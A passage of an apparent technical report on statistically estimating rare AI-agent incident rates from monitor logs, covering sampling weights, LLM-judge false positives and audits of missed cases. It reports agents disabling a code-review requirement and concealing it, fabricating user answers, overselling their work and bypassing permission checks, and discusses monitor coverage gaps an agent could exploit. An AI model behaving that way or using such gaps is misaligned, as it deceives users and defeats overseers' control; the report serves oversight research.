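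where *N* is the number of transcripts in the stratum and *p* is its incident rate. This gives about 424 for the risky group and 990 for the others, or a split of 30% to 70%. Most of the readings go to the group with only one incident, because that group is 49 times larger and a single find there changes the estimate so much.

Dividing the budget to find as many incidents as possible makes the estimate worse. If reviewers spend 9,800 of the 10,000 readings on the risky group, they find three times as many incidents as with the best split for estimation, but the standard error is five times as large. If they spend all 10,000 on the risky group, transcripts in the other group have an inclusion probability of zero. The estimate would then average nine, and reviewers could not tell from the data that an incident was missing.

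The allocation rule also requires the incident rates, which the developer is trying to estimate. The developer can substitute rates from an earlier sample, but the rule then assigns no readings to any stratum where that sample contained no incidents. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) guards against this by setting a floor under each stratum's estimated variance and a minimum number of human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) requires at least one audit in every nonempty stratum. One is too few here, because if the developer read a single transcript from the stratum of 980,000 and found an incident, the estimate would count it as 980,000 incidents.

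Automatic scores can also direct human review to the wrong transcripts. In an experiment in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), an automated judge gave nearly perfect scores to the answers in its top stratum. The allocation rule therefore estimated that those answers hardly varied and cut the stratum's human labels from 25 to five, but people rated only 77% of the answers positively. An agent monitor could cause the same mistake by giving every transcript in a stratum the same low suspicion score. The developer would then read the fewest transcripts from the stratum where its estimate of the risk was furthest off.

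The benefit of uneven sampling depends on how much the strata differ. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that it saved at most 12.9% of human reviews, even when an automated judge predicted human ratings far better in one stratum than in the other. The saving in the example above is much larger because the risky transcripts have more than 400 times the incident rate of the rest. A developer with no reliable evidence about where incidents occur may do better to sample every stratum at the same rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* found that this gave the strongest guarantee among the fixed designs it compared.

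### Sampling in proportion to suspicion

If a monitor gives every transcript a suspicion score, the developer can set a separate inclusion probability for each one instead of grouping them into a few strata. Pinterest, the image-sharing company, has used this approach every day for more than a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the weight for each item, which in Pinterest's usual configuration has the form:

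weight = *C* × (*s*ᵞ + *ε*)

Here *C* is the number of views, *s* is a risk score from an existing safety model, *γ* controls how strongly the score affects selection, and *ε* is a small positive number. An item's chance of being drawn is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. For agents, *C* could be the number of actions in a run.

The score affects only which items Pinterest examines. A separate AI labeller decides whether an item breaks a policy, and the estimate then corrects for each item's chance of selection, much as in the Horvitz–Thompson formula. A poor score therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the 95% interval became 63% wider, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. The constant *ε* gives even an item with the lowest possible score some chance of selection. Items with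 no score can receive the day's median score, so that new content can still be selected. A developer would need a similar rule for agent runs that its monitor had not yet scored.

In production at Pinterest, samples weighted by the score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size weighted only by views. But relying too heavily on the score can widen the interval. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, raising *γ* from 0, which ignores the score, to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but reduced the effective sample size to about 800. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, and wider than at 0.

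The earlier example shows why. Suppose a monitor scores each risky transcript 49 and each of the others 1. With *γ* at 1, the 10,000 readings split evenly between the two groups, and the standard error is 15. Raising *γ* to 2 moves the split to 9,800 risky transcripts and 200 others, and the standard error rises to 70. Nearly all of that error comes from the one incident with a low score. Reviewers have a 1 in 4,900 chance of reading it, and doing so would add 4,900 to the estimate.

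Pinterest's simulation assumed that 0.5% of items broke a policy, a rate 5,000 times higher than one per million. A developer looking for severe agent incidents would have far fewer confirmed cases for choosing *γ*, and so more reason to keep *γ* low. The developer could also combine the two methods, as *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* proposes. It would fix the number of transcripts to read in each stratum and use the scores only to choose which ones, so a badly calibrated score couldn't reduce the number read in any stratum.

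### Anthropic's sampling fractions

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a stratified design, though its purpose is to catch misbehaviour and not to estimate a rate. According to the passage that thezvi quotes, automated monitors read some internal traffic in full and sample the rest at fractions as low as 0.02%. Treated purely as a sampling design, with the strata labelled by letter, the fractions have these consequences:

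| Stratum | Fraction sampled | One incident found counts as | Finding none still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 25% | 4 | 10 |
| C | 5% | 20 | 58 |
| D | 0.2% | 500 | about 1,500 |
| E | 0.02% | 5,000 | about 15,000 |

The last two columns assume that the monitor detects every incident in the transcripts it reads. If it found eight incidents in stratum A and one in stratum D, the raw count would be nine but the estimated total would be 508, with a standard error of about 500. A developer that published only the raw count would make it seem that nearly all its incidents happened in stratum A.

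The fractions alone are not enough to calculate the real weights. In the quoted wording, the 0.02% draw applies to all traffic, on top of the other draws. An item in stratum D would then have two chances of selection, so its inclusion probability would be about 0.22% and its weight about 455. The report also describes the 0.02% coverage as inconsistent, so 5,000 is only a nominal weight.

The monitors sample completions, the individual responses a model produces during a run, but the developer wants to count incidents. Suppose Anthropic samples each completion independently with a probability of 0.2%. An incident visible in only one completion has a 0.2% chance of being sampled, so each one sampled should count as 500 incidents. An incident visible in 50 completions has about a 9.5% chance of being sampled at least once, so it should count as about 10.5. Counting it as 500 would overstate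 the number of such incidents by a factor of nearly 50.

Staff read only a small part of the sampled traffic, about 50 transcripts a week, or 2,600 a year. A second stage filters out common false alarms and brings them the most concerning cases. If staff chose transcripts at random and one in a million contained an incident, they would have about a 0.3% chance of finding one in a year, so it makes sense to read the most suspicious cases instead. But this makes it much harder to know the chance that an incident in stratum D reaches them. That chance equals the 0.2% sampling rate multiplied by the chance that the monitor, the filter and the final selection all keep the incident. If half of the sampled incidents reach staff, each confirmed incident should count as 1,000 rather than 500.

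The fractions describe Anthropic's monitoring up to mid-July 2026 and may be out of date. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, had already listed better coverage of internal monitoring as a goal. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal agentic use of its frontier models.

### How targeted searches destroy known probabilities

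Targeted searches find incidents much faster than random sampling. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested a policy that chooses which scenarios to run next based on earlier results, favouring those where a failure would do the most damage. With 50 trials, the policy found 86% of the failures, weighted by impact, that a searcher with perfect knowledge could have found, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly. The advantage shrank as the number of trials approached the number of scenarios.

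A developer can't estimate a rate from such a search by dividing the failures found by the number of trials, because the search is designed to find failures. Reweighting the results is also difficult. Suppose reviewers sample a stratum at 0.2% and find one incident, and then an employee's tip leads them to a second. The first counts as 500 incidents, but the second has no known weight because nobody knows how likely an employee was to notice and report it. Counting it as 500 too would double the estimate without justification. Similarly, if reviewers find an incident and then read other runs of the same task, the extra transcripts help them understand the incident, but any further cases they find that way don't belong in the weighted total.

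The developer can search for incidents and still estimate the total if it searches first. It then removes the incidents it found from the log, counts each as one, and draws a random sample from the remaining transcripts. If the search finds three incidents and a 0.2% sample of the rest finds one, the estimated total is 3 + 1/0.002 = 503. The search doesn't bias this estimate, however the reviewers conducted it, because each incident they missed still has a 0.2% chance of being sampled.

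A search by a fixed rule is easier to interpret than one based on tips or hunches. In Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, the second stage covered all 9.2 million that the first stage flagged and none of the other 472 million or so. Anthropic could therefore count the incidents in the flagged transcripts without weighting, but it would have needed a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many incidents it missed.

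### Activity with an inclusion probability of zero

If the sampling plan leaves out some of the agents' activity, the estimate will omit any incidents there. The Horvitz–Thompson formula can't correct for this because it divides by each incident's probability of being sampled, which is zero for those incidents. Sampling more transcripts from the rest of the log makes the estimate more precise, but it still excludes the omitted activity.

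Some of these gaps are easy to close. Anthropic excludes certain kinds of use from its monitoring but still logs most of it, according to the passage thezvi quotes, so it could draw a small random sample from those logs at any time. thezvi argues for giving every output some small random chance of being monitored, however harmless it seems. The argument is stronger if an agent can guess where the gaps are, and Anthropic concedes in its report that a sufficiently aware model could in principle do this. If an agent behaved worse where it expected no monitoring, its incidents would be concentrated in the part of the log that isn't sampled, and the rate measured elsewhere would be far too low for the whole log.

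If a developer keeps its transcripts, it can also add missing flags later. The setting that turned off the bioweapon filters on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models also stopped the system from recording which conversations the filters would have flagged. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that Anthropic later ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had retained. Excluding deliberate tests of the safeguards, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

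This repair is impossible for activity that nobody recorded, such as the deletion of computing jobs at Anthropic that staff noticed only from the damage. That activity had an inclusion probability of zero, so the company would have missed it even if it had sampled all its other traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's current controls would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing permission checks, but that its monitoring still does not cover all internal use.

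Unrecorded runs may have a higher incident rate than recorded ones, and a developer can't estimate the difference from the recorded runs alone. In the deleted-jobs case, outdated instructions put the sub-agents outside monitoring and also switched off their permission checks, so the unrecorded agents were less restricted. Suppose a developer records 95% of its runs and estimates 10 incidents among them. The missing 5% would add about 0.5 incidents at the same rate, but about 10.5 at 20 times that rate, making the true total more than double the estimate.

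The developer should still report an incident that staff notice from its damage, but as a known case listed separately from the weighted estimate. It shows that at least one incident happened outside the log, but not how many others did, because staff find incidents this way only when something people are using breaks. If the agent had copied the jobs' data instead of deleting the jobs, staff might never have noticed.

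Developers can at least disclose how large the gaps are. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies report the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. This fraction can reveal unrecorded activity only if its denominator comes from a source other than the transcript log, such as the total computing time the company's models used. If a fifth of all outputs never reached the log, monitoring every logged output would cover only 80% of the total.

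## Automated flagging and its errors

An automated monitor usually reads the selected transcripts first and flags the suspicious ones. When incidents are very rare, false positives outnumber true positives so heavily that the number of flags is almost useless for estimating the number of incidents until people have checked the flagged transcripts.

### How a language model judge produces a flag

Many monitors are language model judges, general-purpose models that read a transcript and decide whether it contains a particular behaviour. The judge follows a rubric, a written definition of the behaviour with instructions for recognising it. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which the research lab published in August 2026, includes the full text of two rubrics. One covers overselling, in which an agent leads its user to believe that its work is better, more complete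 or more thoroughly checked than it is. The judge works through four steps:

1. It lists the agent's claims, such as "all tests pass".
2. It looks for evidence of each claim in the tool results and the agent's reasoning. If the agent never ran the tests, the claim has no support.
3. It considers whether a reasonable user would be misled, and whether the agent could easily have given an accurate account.
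4. It screens out cases that don't count, such as a gap that the agent disclosed in the same message.

The judge then writes out its reasoning and records, in separate fields, whether the behaviour is present, whether that was a tough call, and whether the case is severe. The severity field lets a developer count severe cases without losing the milder ones. Under Transluce's rubrics, the judge may mark a case as severe only if the transcript contains strong evidence of severity, and anything unknown counts as not severe. This reduces false flags, but the judge will miss incidents whose damage happened outside the transcript.

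A second model can then check the first model's flags. Transluce had its second model write the strongest case that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn a flag. People read the remaining flags, or at least the most serious ones.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a log holds 10 million transcripts, 10 of which contain a severe incident. A monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless transcripts.

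| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an incident | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | about 10,000 |

Only nine of about 10,009 flags are real, or roughly one in 1,100. In general, if *p* is the true incident rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are real = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

A perfectly sensitive monitor would add just one real flag. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1,000 per million to about 0.9 per million. If the same monitor were used to detect a behaviour found in 2% of transcripts, about 95% of its flags would be real.

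A monitor's results on a benchmark can therefore be misleading. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 2,264 actions by agents operating computers, of which human annotators had labelled 1,000 (44%) as misaligned. The share is this high because the researchers inserted deviations into harmless runs and kept runs in which an attack on the agent had succeeded. Almost 90% of the best detector's flags were correct, and it caught 77% of the misaligned actions. These figures imply that it also flagged about 6.8% of the harmless actions. At the same rates, if one action in a million were misaligned, about one flag in 90,000 would be correct.

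MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had the same problem with judges it was already using. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 judges that check the products' output for failures such as mishandling a student's safety or stating false facts. Over six months, they reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second judge did not corroborate 94% of these. On a test set of 2,482 synthetic cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were real.

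### Reducing the number of false flags

MagicSchool rewrote its rubrics so that only clear, material failures counted, chose the best model for each judge, and ran many of the judges several times on each case. A case counted as a failure only if every run agreed. Flags on the test set fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were real failures rose from 0.6% to 49%. The judges also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of deliberately severe failures.

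These gains may not carry over fully to new cases, because the team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them. The team also audited the two sets of flags differently, using fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier flags. Failures were also far more common in the test set than one in a million.

Repeated runs reduce false flags only if their errors differ. If the errors were independent, requiring two runs to agree would cut a false positive rate of 0.1% to one in a million. The monitor in the earlier example would then flag about 10 harmless transcripts instead of 10,000, while its sensitivity would fall from 90% to 81%. But the same model reading the same transcript tends to make the same mistake. If half of the false flags come from transcripts the model misjudges every time, about 5,000 will remain however many runs the developer adds. Requiring five independent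 runs to agree would also reduce sensitivity from 90% to 59%. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this trade-off because their judges work offline, and they still record cases on which the runs disagree. They would not require agreement between runs when moderating live conversations.

A verifier built on a different model may share fewer of the first judge's mistakes. Suppose it rejects 94% of the false flags in the example and keeps 90% of the real ones. About 600 harmless transcripts and eight incidents would remain. About one flag in 75 would then be real, and a small team could read all the remaining transcripts.

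The first stage can be simpler than a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that reported success on tasks they had failed. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, a simple detector based on word frequencies found 72% of these false successes. The best language model judge found 13%, barely more than the 10% expected from random flagging. The simple detector also ran more than 3,000 times faster. But even with false successes making up about 7% of the runs, half of its flags were wrong. It flagged about 5% of the other runs. At that rate, a log of 10 million runs would produce over 500,000 false flags.

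### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A developer might try to avoid reading the flags by estimating how many are false and subtracting them. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how it works. Flags come from real incidents and from harmless transcripts, so:

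flag rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting a language model judge's scores for its error rates, which are estimated from examples that people have labelled. This works well when the thing being measured is common. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, the judge will approve 60% of its answers, and the correction recovers the true figure: (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 50%. If the developer mistakenly estimated the false positive rate as 31%, the result would still be about 49%.

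### Why the correction breaks for rare incidents

In the log of 10 million transcripts, the monitor flags 0.10009%. If the developer knows that the false positive rate is exactly 0.1%, the formula returns the correct answer of one incident per million. A tiny error in that rate ruins the estimate:

| False positive rate the developer uses | Estimated rate per million | Estimated incidents in the log |
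|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 112 | 1,122 |
| 0.10% (correct) | 1 | 10 |
| 0.11% | −110 | −1,102 |

If people labelled 100,000 harmless transcripts to measure the false positive rate, the standard error would be 0.01 percentage points. That is 100 per million, or 100 times the true incident rate. Reducing the standard error to one per million would take about a billion labelled transcripts, 100 times as many as the log contains.

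The variance formula that Edwards and colleagues give shows where the uncertainty comes from. If *q* is the flag rate among *n* transcripts, and the developer has measured *s* on *m* known incidents and *f* on *r* harmless transcripts, then:

variance = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *s*(1 − *s*)*p*²/*m* + *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)²/*r*] / (*s* − *f*)²

With 10 million transcripts in the log, 100 known incidents and 100,000 labelled harmless transcripts, each term contributes a standard error of:

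| Source of uncertainty | Standard error, per million |
|---|---|
| Chance variation in the number of flags | 11 |
| Measured sensitivity | 0.03 |
| Measured false positive rate | 111 |

Even if the developer knew the false positive rate exactly, the standard error of the estimated incident rate would be 11 times the true rate. This is because the number of false flags varies by about 100 between logs of this size, and there are only nine real incidents.

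The problem can also appear at much higher rates. Edwards and colleagues applied the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate study of the test, one of 32 people without HIV had tested positive, which suggests a false positive rate of about 3%. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

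Negative estimates are a common sign that the false positive rate is too uncertain. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often AI systems recommended items that were in a catalogue. For films, the false positive rate was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. This would be dangerous for an incident rate, because the last row of the example would become an estimate of no incidents in a log that contains 10.

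The error rates must also be the same in the log as in the labelled transcripts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's measured error rates for another model depends on this assumption. A developer might measure the false positive rate on coding sessions and then apply it to a log that includes security tests, where ordinary work often looks like an attack. The log's actual rate could easily differ from the measured one by far more than 0.01 percentage points.

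### Reviewing the flags

If people read all 10,009 flags and classify them correctly, they confirm nine incidents. The false positive rate then drops out of the calculation:

estimated incidents = confirmed incidents / sensitivity

Dividing the 9 real incidents that were flagged by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 10 incidents in total. The developer still has to estimate how many incidents went unflagged, but an error in the sensitivity has a modest effect. If the developer assumed a sensitivity of 80% instead, the estimate would be about 11.

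Reviewing every flag at five minutes each would take about 830 hours. Reading a random tenth of them would save time but would find only 0.9 incidents on average. A verifier is more useful. The one described earlier would leave about 608 flags, which would take about 50 hours to review. The developer would then divide the confirmed count by the combined sensitivity of both stages, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

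OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised few enough alerts for people to check. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reported that the company sent the roughly 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts for human review. The monitor raised at most about 100 of these alerts per million runs, so its false positive rate for them was at most a tenth of the rate in the example. AINews also reported that the monitor consistently outperformed employees' reports of problems. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the monitor's sensitivity, because the monitor and the employees could have missed the same incidents.

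The monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity, so there was nothing to review at that level. This could mean that no such incidents occurred or that the monitor failed to detect them. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't settle which. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which found that a judge caught only about a fifth of the defects in a company's transaction agents, notes that no reweighting can recover the true rate from a monitor that flags nothing.

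### Transluce's study of 8,600 coding sessions

Transluce used language model judges to measure how often coding agents misbehave in real use. It studied about 8,600 sessions, some from its own internal use of coding agents and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of open-source developers' sessions collected automatically from public code repositories.

Besides overselling, the study measured monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or bypasses a check on its work without the user's permission. Either behaviour counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Flagrant cases were either blatant and persistent or contained evidence of malicious intent. Serious consequences included putting unreviewed code into live use or making a destructive change hard to reverse.

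In one severe case of monitor evasion, the agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its code into the project's main branch. It switched off that requirement, merged the code, and switched the requirement back on. It had told the user only that it was merging. In a severe case of overselling, a broken tool returned 16 blank answers to questions meant for the user. The agent made up answers and recorded them as the user's decisions.

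Claude Fable drafted each rubric from an informal description of the behaviour, examples of other rubrics and annotated transcripts, and Transluce's researchers rewrote the draft where needed. They then tried it on 100 randomly chosen runs, checked some of the cases marked severe, and compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand. After several rounds of changes, they used GPT-5.6 Sol as a sceptical verifier for the severe cases, read the cases where the two models disagreed, and revised the rubric again. The final judge was Claude Opus 5.

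The results differed greatly between the two sources:

| Behaviour and source | Sessions | Any severity | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, public | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Monitor evasion, Transluce | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, public | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Overselling, Transluce | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The widely quoted rates of about 2% therefore apply only to the public sessions. Pooling the two sources would give about 1.1% for each behaviour, too low for the public sessions and far too high for Transluce's.

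Part of the gap in monitor evasion may come from opportunity, because an agent can't evade a check in a session that has none. One public user accounted for 41 of the severe cases, almost half the total, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit rules for reviewing code. Without those 41 cases, the severe rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. Because so many cases share one user's instructions, an interval that treated the sessions as independent would be too narrow. Opportunity is a weaker explanation for the gap in overselling, because an agent can oversell its work in almost any session.

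Transluce did not publish a sensitivity or false positive rate for its judges, so their accuracy is uncertain. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless public sessions as severe, the true rate of severe monitor evasion would be about 1.0% instead of 1.9%. In the 3,671 internal sessions, the rate rounds to 0.0%, so the judge marked at most one session as severe, and its false positive rate there was probably below about 0.13%. At that rate, no more than six or seven of the roughly 95 severe flags in the public sessions would be false. But the public sessions contained more checks to evade, which may have given the judge more chances to mistake an innocent action for evasion.

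The judge probably missed cases as well. It had to read a whole transcript to notice that an agent had left out a required step, and it often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered because it couldn't see the rest of the code. It was also sometimes unclear whether the user had permitted an action. One user kept giving work to an agent that had repeatedly overridden the protection on the main branch, which may have meant the user didn't mind.

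### Why the study can't rank models

Transluce published rates for each model but warned against comparing them. The judge found overselling of any severity in 62% of Claude Haiku 4.5's public sessions, 34.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 17% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Given the warning, these differences may not mean that newer and larger models are more honest about their work.

But users chose which model to give each task, so the models worked on different tasks under different instructions. If people used Haiku 4.5 mainly in projects with unreliable tests, for example, its sessions would contain more failures that it could hide. One user with strict review rules could also raise the rate of monitor evasion for the model they preferred.

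Some samples were also very small. Opus 4.7's overselling rate came from 46 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. Opus 4.6's rate is much more precise because it came from 3,741 sessions, but the models' tasks still weren't comparable. A fair comparison would require giving every model the same tasks, which Transluce hopes future studies will do.

### Is a 2% event severe?

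Transluce's severe cases fit this report's definition of a severe incident because they meet a stated threshold of harm or flagrant disobedience, but that threshold is much lower than the one for Anthropic's break-ins. The case in which the agent invented 16 answers counted as severe because it was flagrant, but the harm was slight. The agent had recorded the answers on a separate branch, and it reversed the change after the user objected.

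The 1.9% rate, or 19,000 per million, is also about 450 times the highest of the four rates from Anthropic's scans. If a developer put both kinds of event in a single "severe" category, unauthorised merges would make up nearly the entire count, and a tenfold rise in break-ins could leave the total almost unchanged. It makes more sense to treat Transluce's cases as a middle tier and count attacks on outsiders, large losses of data and similar events separately.

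The middle tier is much easier to measure. About 95 cases in 5,000 sessions would give a standard error of around 10% of the rate if the cases were independent. False flags also wouldn't far outnumber the real cases. But the rate of unauthorised merges isn't enough on its own to estimate how often an agent will break into another company.

### Judges that change

The incident rate can appear to change when only the judge has changed. When a supplier upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's judges, the share of outputs that passed its factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Rohlfs and colleagues had to investigate to establish that the products had not got worse.

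Two judges can also disagree consistently. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) measured how often models chose murder in simulated scenarios. They found that an earlier judge based on GPT-4.1 had reported about twice as many cases as it should have. The excess varied between models, so halving every result would not have corrected it. They regraded the scenarios with another judge.

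Results also shifted between batches of tests. An apparent gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 points when de la Fuente and Conmy tested them together. They now test models in the same session where possible, or remeasure the original model in each batch and check that the result matches earlier ones. The tests were simulated, but a developer comparing this month's log with last month's faces the same risk.

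When incidents are rare, the number of flags can reveal a rise in a monitor's false positive rate but not a drop in its sensitivity. If an upgrade doubled the false positive rate in the earlier example from 0.1% to 0.2%, the monitor would raise about 20,000 flags instead of 10,000, and the developer would notice. If the upgrade instead halved the sensitivity, the monitor would lose only four or five flags out of 10,009, and the developer would not notice that it was now missing more than half of the incidents.

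Before replacing a judge, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same transcripts, including some with known incidents, and read the cases on which they differ. It also needs to keep records of the judging, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing the judge's input, rubric and decision alongside each transcript. The developer needs a rule for failed runs too, because if a judge crashes and the software records "no flag", the incident rate will appear to fall. De la Fuente and Conmy avoid this by reporting no overall rate if any call to the judge fails.

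### Reviewers who dismiss real problems

Human reviewers also make mistakes. At Anthropic, they dismissed flags on training environments that were in fact faulty. In spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Other developers can't take an error rate from this case, because Anthropic has not reported how often the mistake occurred and reviewing an environment differs from reviewing a transcript.

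The base-rate problem makes this kind of mistake more likely. A reviewer who dismissed all 10,009 flags in the example without reading them would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Someone who has seen hundreds of false alarms in a row also has good reason to expect the next one to be false. A developer can test for this by mixing transcripts with known incidents into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers confirm. If they confirm 75%, the estimate has to account for it:

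estimated incidents = confirmed incidents / (monitor's sensitivity × share of flagged incidents that reviewers confirm)

Reviewers would then confirm about 6.75 of the nine flagged incidents on average, and 6.75 / (0.9 × 0.75) = 10.

Wrongly confirming harmless flags can distort the estimate as much as missing real incidents. If reviewers confirmed just one in 1,000 of the harmless flags, they would add 10 false incidents to the nine real ones and roughly double the measured rate. The three people who labelled each action for Ning and colleagues agreed closely, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the researchers still had to settle some disagreements by majority vote. A second and third reviewer could remove most of the false incidents by rereading only the 19 or so confirmed cases.

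## Estimating the incidents that nobody flagged

Once staff have read every flag, they know how many incidents the monitor caught, and almost all the remaining uncertainty is about how many it missed. In the example log of 10 million transcripts, the monitor raised about 10,000 flags and staff confirmed nine incidents. The estimate of 10 incidents in total assumes the monitor's sensitivity is 90%, which staff can't check from the flagged transcripts. At a sensitivity of 9%, the same nine incidents would imply a total of 100, and at 0.9% they would imply 1,000.

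### Reading unflagged transcripts at random

The simplest check is for people to read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. If they read 3,000 and find no incidents, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate among unflagged transcripts at 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. There are nearly 10 million of these transcripts, so the monitor could still have missed about 10,000 incidents. More reading lowers the limit roughly in proportion:

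| Unflagged transcripts read, none with an incident | Hours at five minutes each | Missed incidents still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 250 | about 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 2,500 | about 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 25,000 | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 250,000 | about 8 |

The audit in the last row would take one person about 125 years of full-time work, and the monitor might still have caught only half of the incidents.

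Finding one incident in a sample of 3,000 transcripts would also leave the total very uncertain. The estimate would be about 3,300 missed incidents, with bounds of about 170 and 16,000. A language model could read far more transcripts than people can, but it would be a second monitor that would miss some incidents too.

In April 2026, Anthropic described a small audit of this kind, meant to check whether the Claude models that grade and monitor other Claude models were covering up bad behaviour. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, and chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. They did not see many important misses. If they spent 50 hours at five minutes per transcript and chose a third of the transcripts at random, they would have read 200 random transcripts. Even if none of those contained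 a miss, the upper bound on the frequency of misses would be 1.5%, or 15,000 per million. An audit of this size can expose a monitor that keeps missing a common problem, but it provides almost no information about a problem that occurs once in a million runs.

### Reading the transcripts closest to the threshold

Many monitors give each transcript a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. The developer can concentrate the audit on transcripts that scored just below it. Suppose the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts contain 90% of the missed incidents. If staff read a random 3,000 of these and find no incidents, there are at most about 100 missed incidents among those 100,000, and so at most about 110 in the whole log.

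The drop in the limit from 10,000 to 110, for the same amount of reading, depends on the assumption that the score ranks true incidents above harmless transcripts. If the band contained 10% of the missed incidents, the limit would be about 1,000. If it contained 1%, the same as its share of the unflagged transcripts, the score would be useless and the limit would be back at 10,000.

This assumption is hard to check. The incidents that staff have confirmed all scored above the threshold, so the developer can learn little from them about how the others scored. The developer can keep part of the budget for reading low-scoring transcripts, and an incident among them would be strong evidence against the ranking. But this check can't confirm the assumption, because even if the developer read 1,500 of those transcripts and found no incidents, there could still be about 20,000 missed ones.

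When a monitor has several stages, the flags that a later stage discarded are a good place to start looking for missed incidents. In Anthropic's pipeline, a second stage removed 95% of the first stage's flags before staff saw them. Anthropic reports that the first stage flagged two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the pipeline did not bring either to staff. A random audit of the discarded flags would have been much more likely to find them than an audit of the whole log.

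By August, according to thezvi, the second stage was cutting false positives by a factor of about 185, but it was also discarding many true positives, including most of them in two of Anthropic's tests. He considers this tolerable if the filter drops true positives more or less at random, and a real problem if it drops them in a predictable pattern. The same distinction matters for estimating a rate. If the filter keeps a random 40% of real incidents, the developer can divide the confirmed count by 0.4 to estimate the total. If it keeps every break-in and drops every accidental deletion, the estimate for deletions will be zero however many occurred.

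### Seeding the log with known incidents

Transcripts with known incidents can test the whole pipeline, not only the reviewers. The developer adds *m* known or constructed incidents, called seeds, to the log before the monitor reads it. If staff confirm *k* of them, the combined sensitivity of the monitor, any filters and the reviewers is about *k*/*m*. The developer then divides the number of confirmed real incidents by *k*/*m* to estimate the total. Reviewers must not know which transcripts are seeds, and the final count must exclude them.

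Seeding needs far less reading than a random audit. If staff confirm every seed, the lower bound on sensitivity at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/*m*):

| Seeds, all confirmed | Sensitivity is at least |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 60 | 95% |

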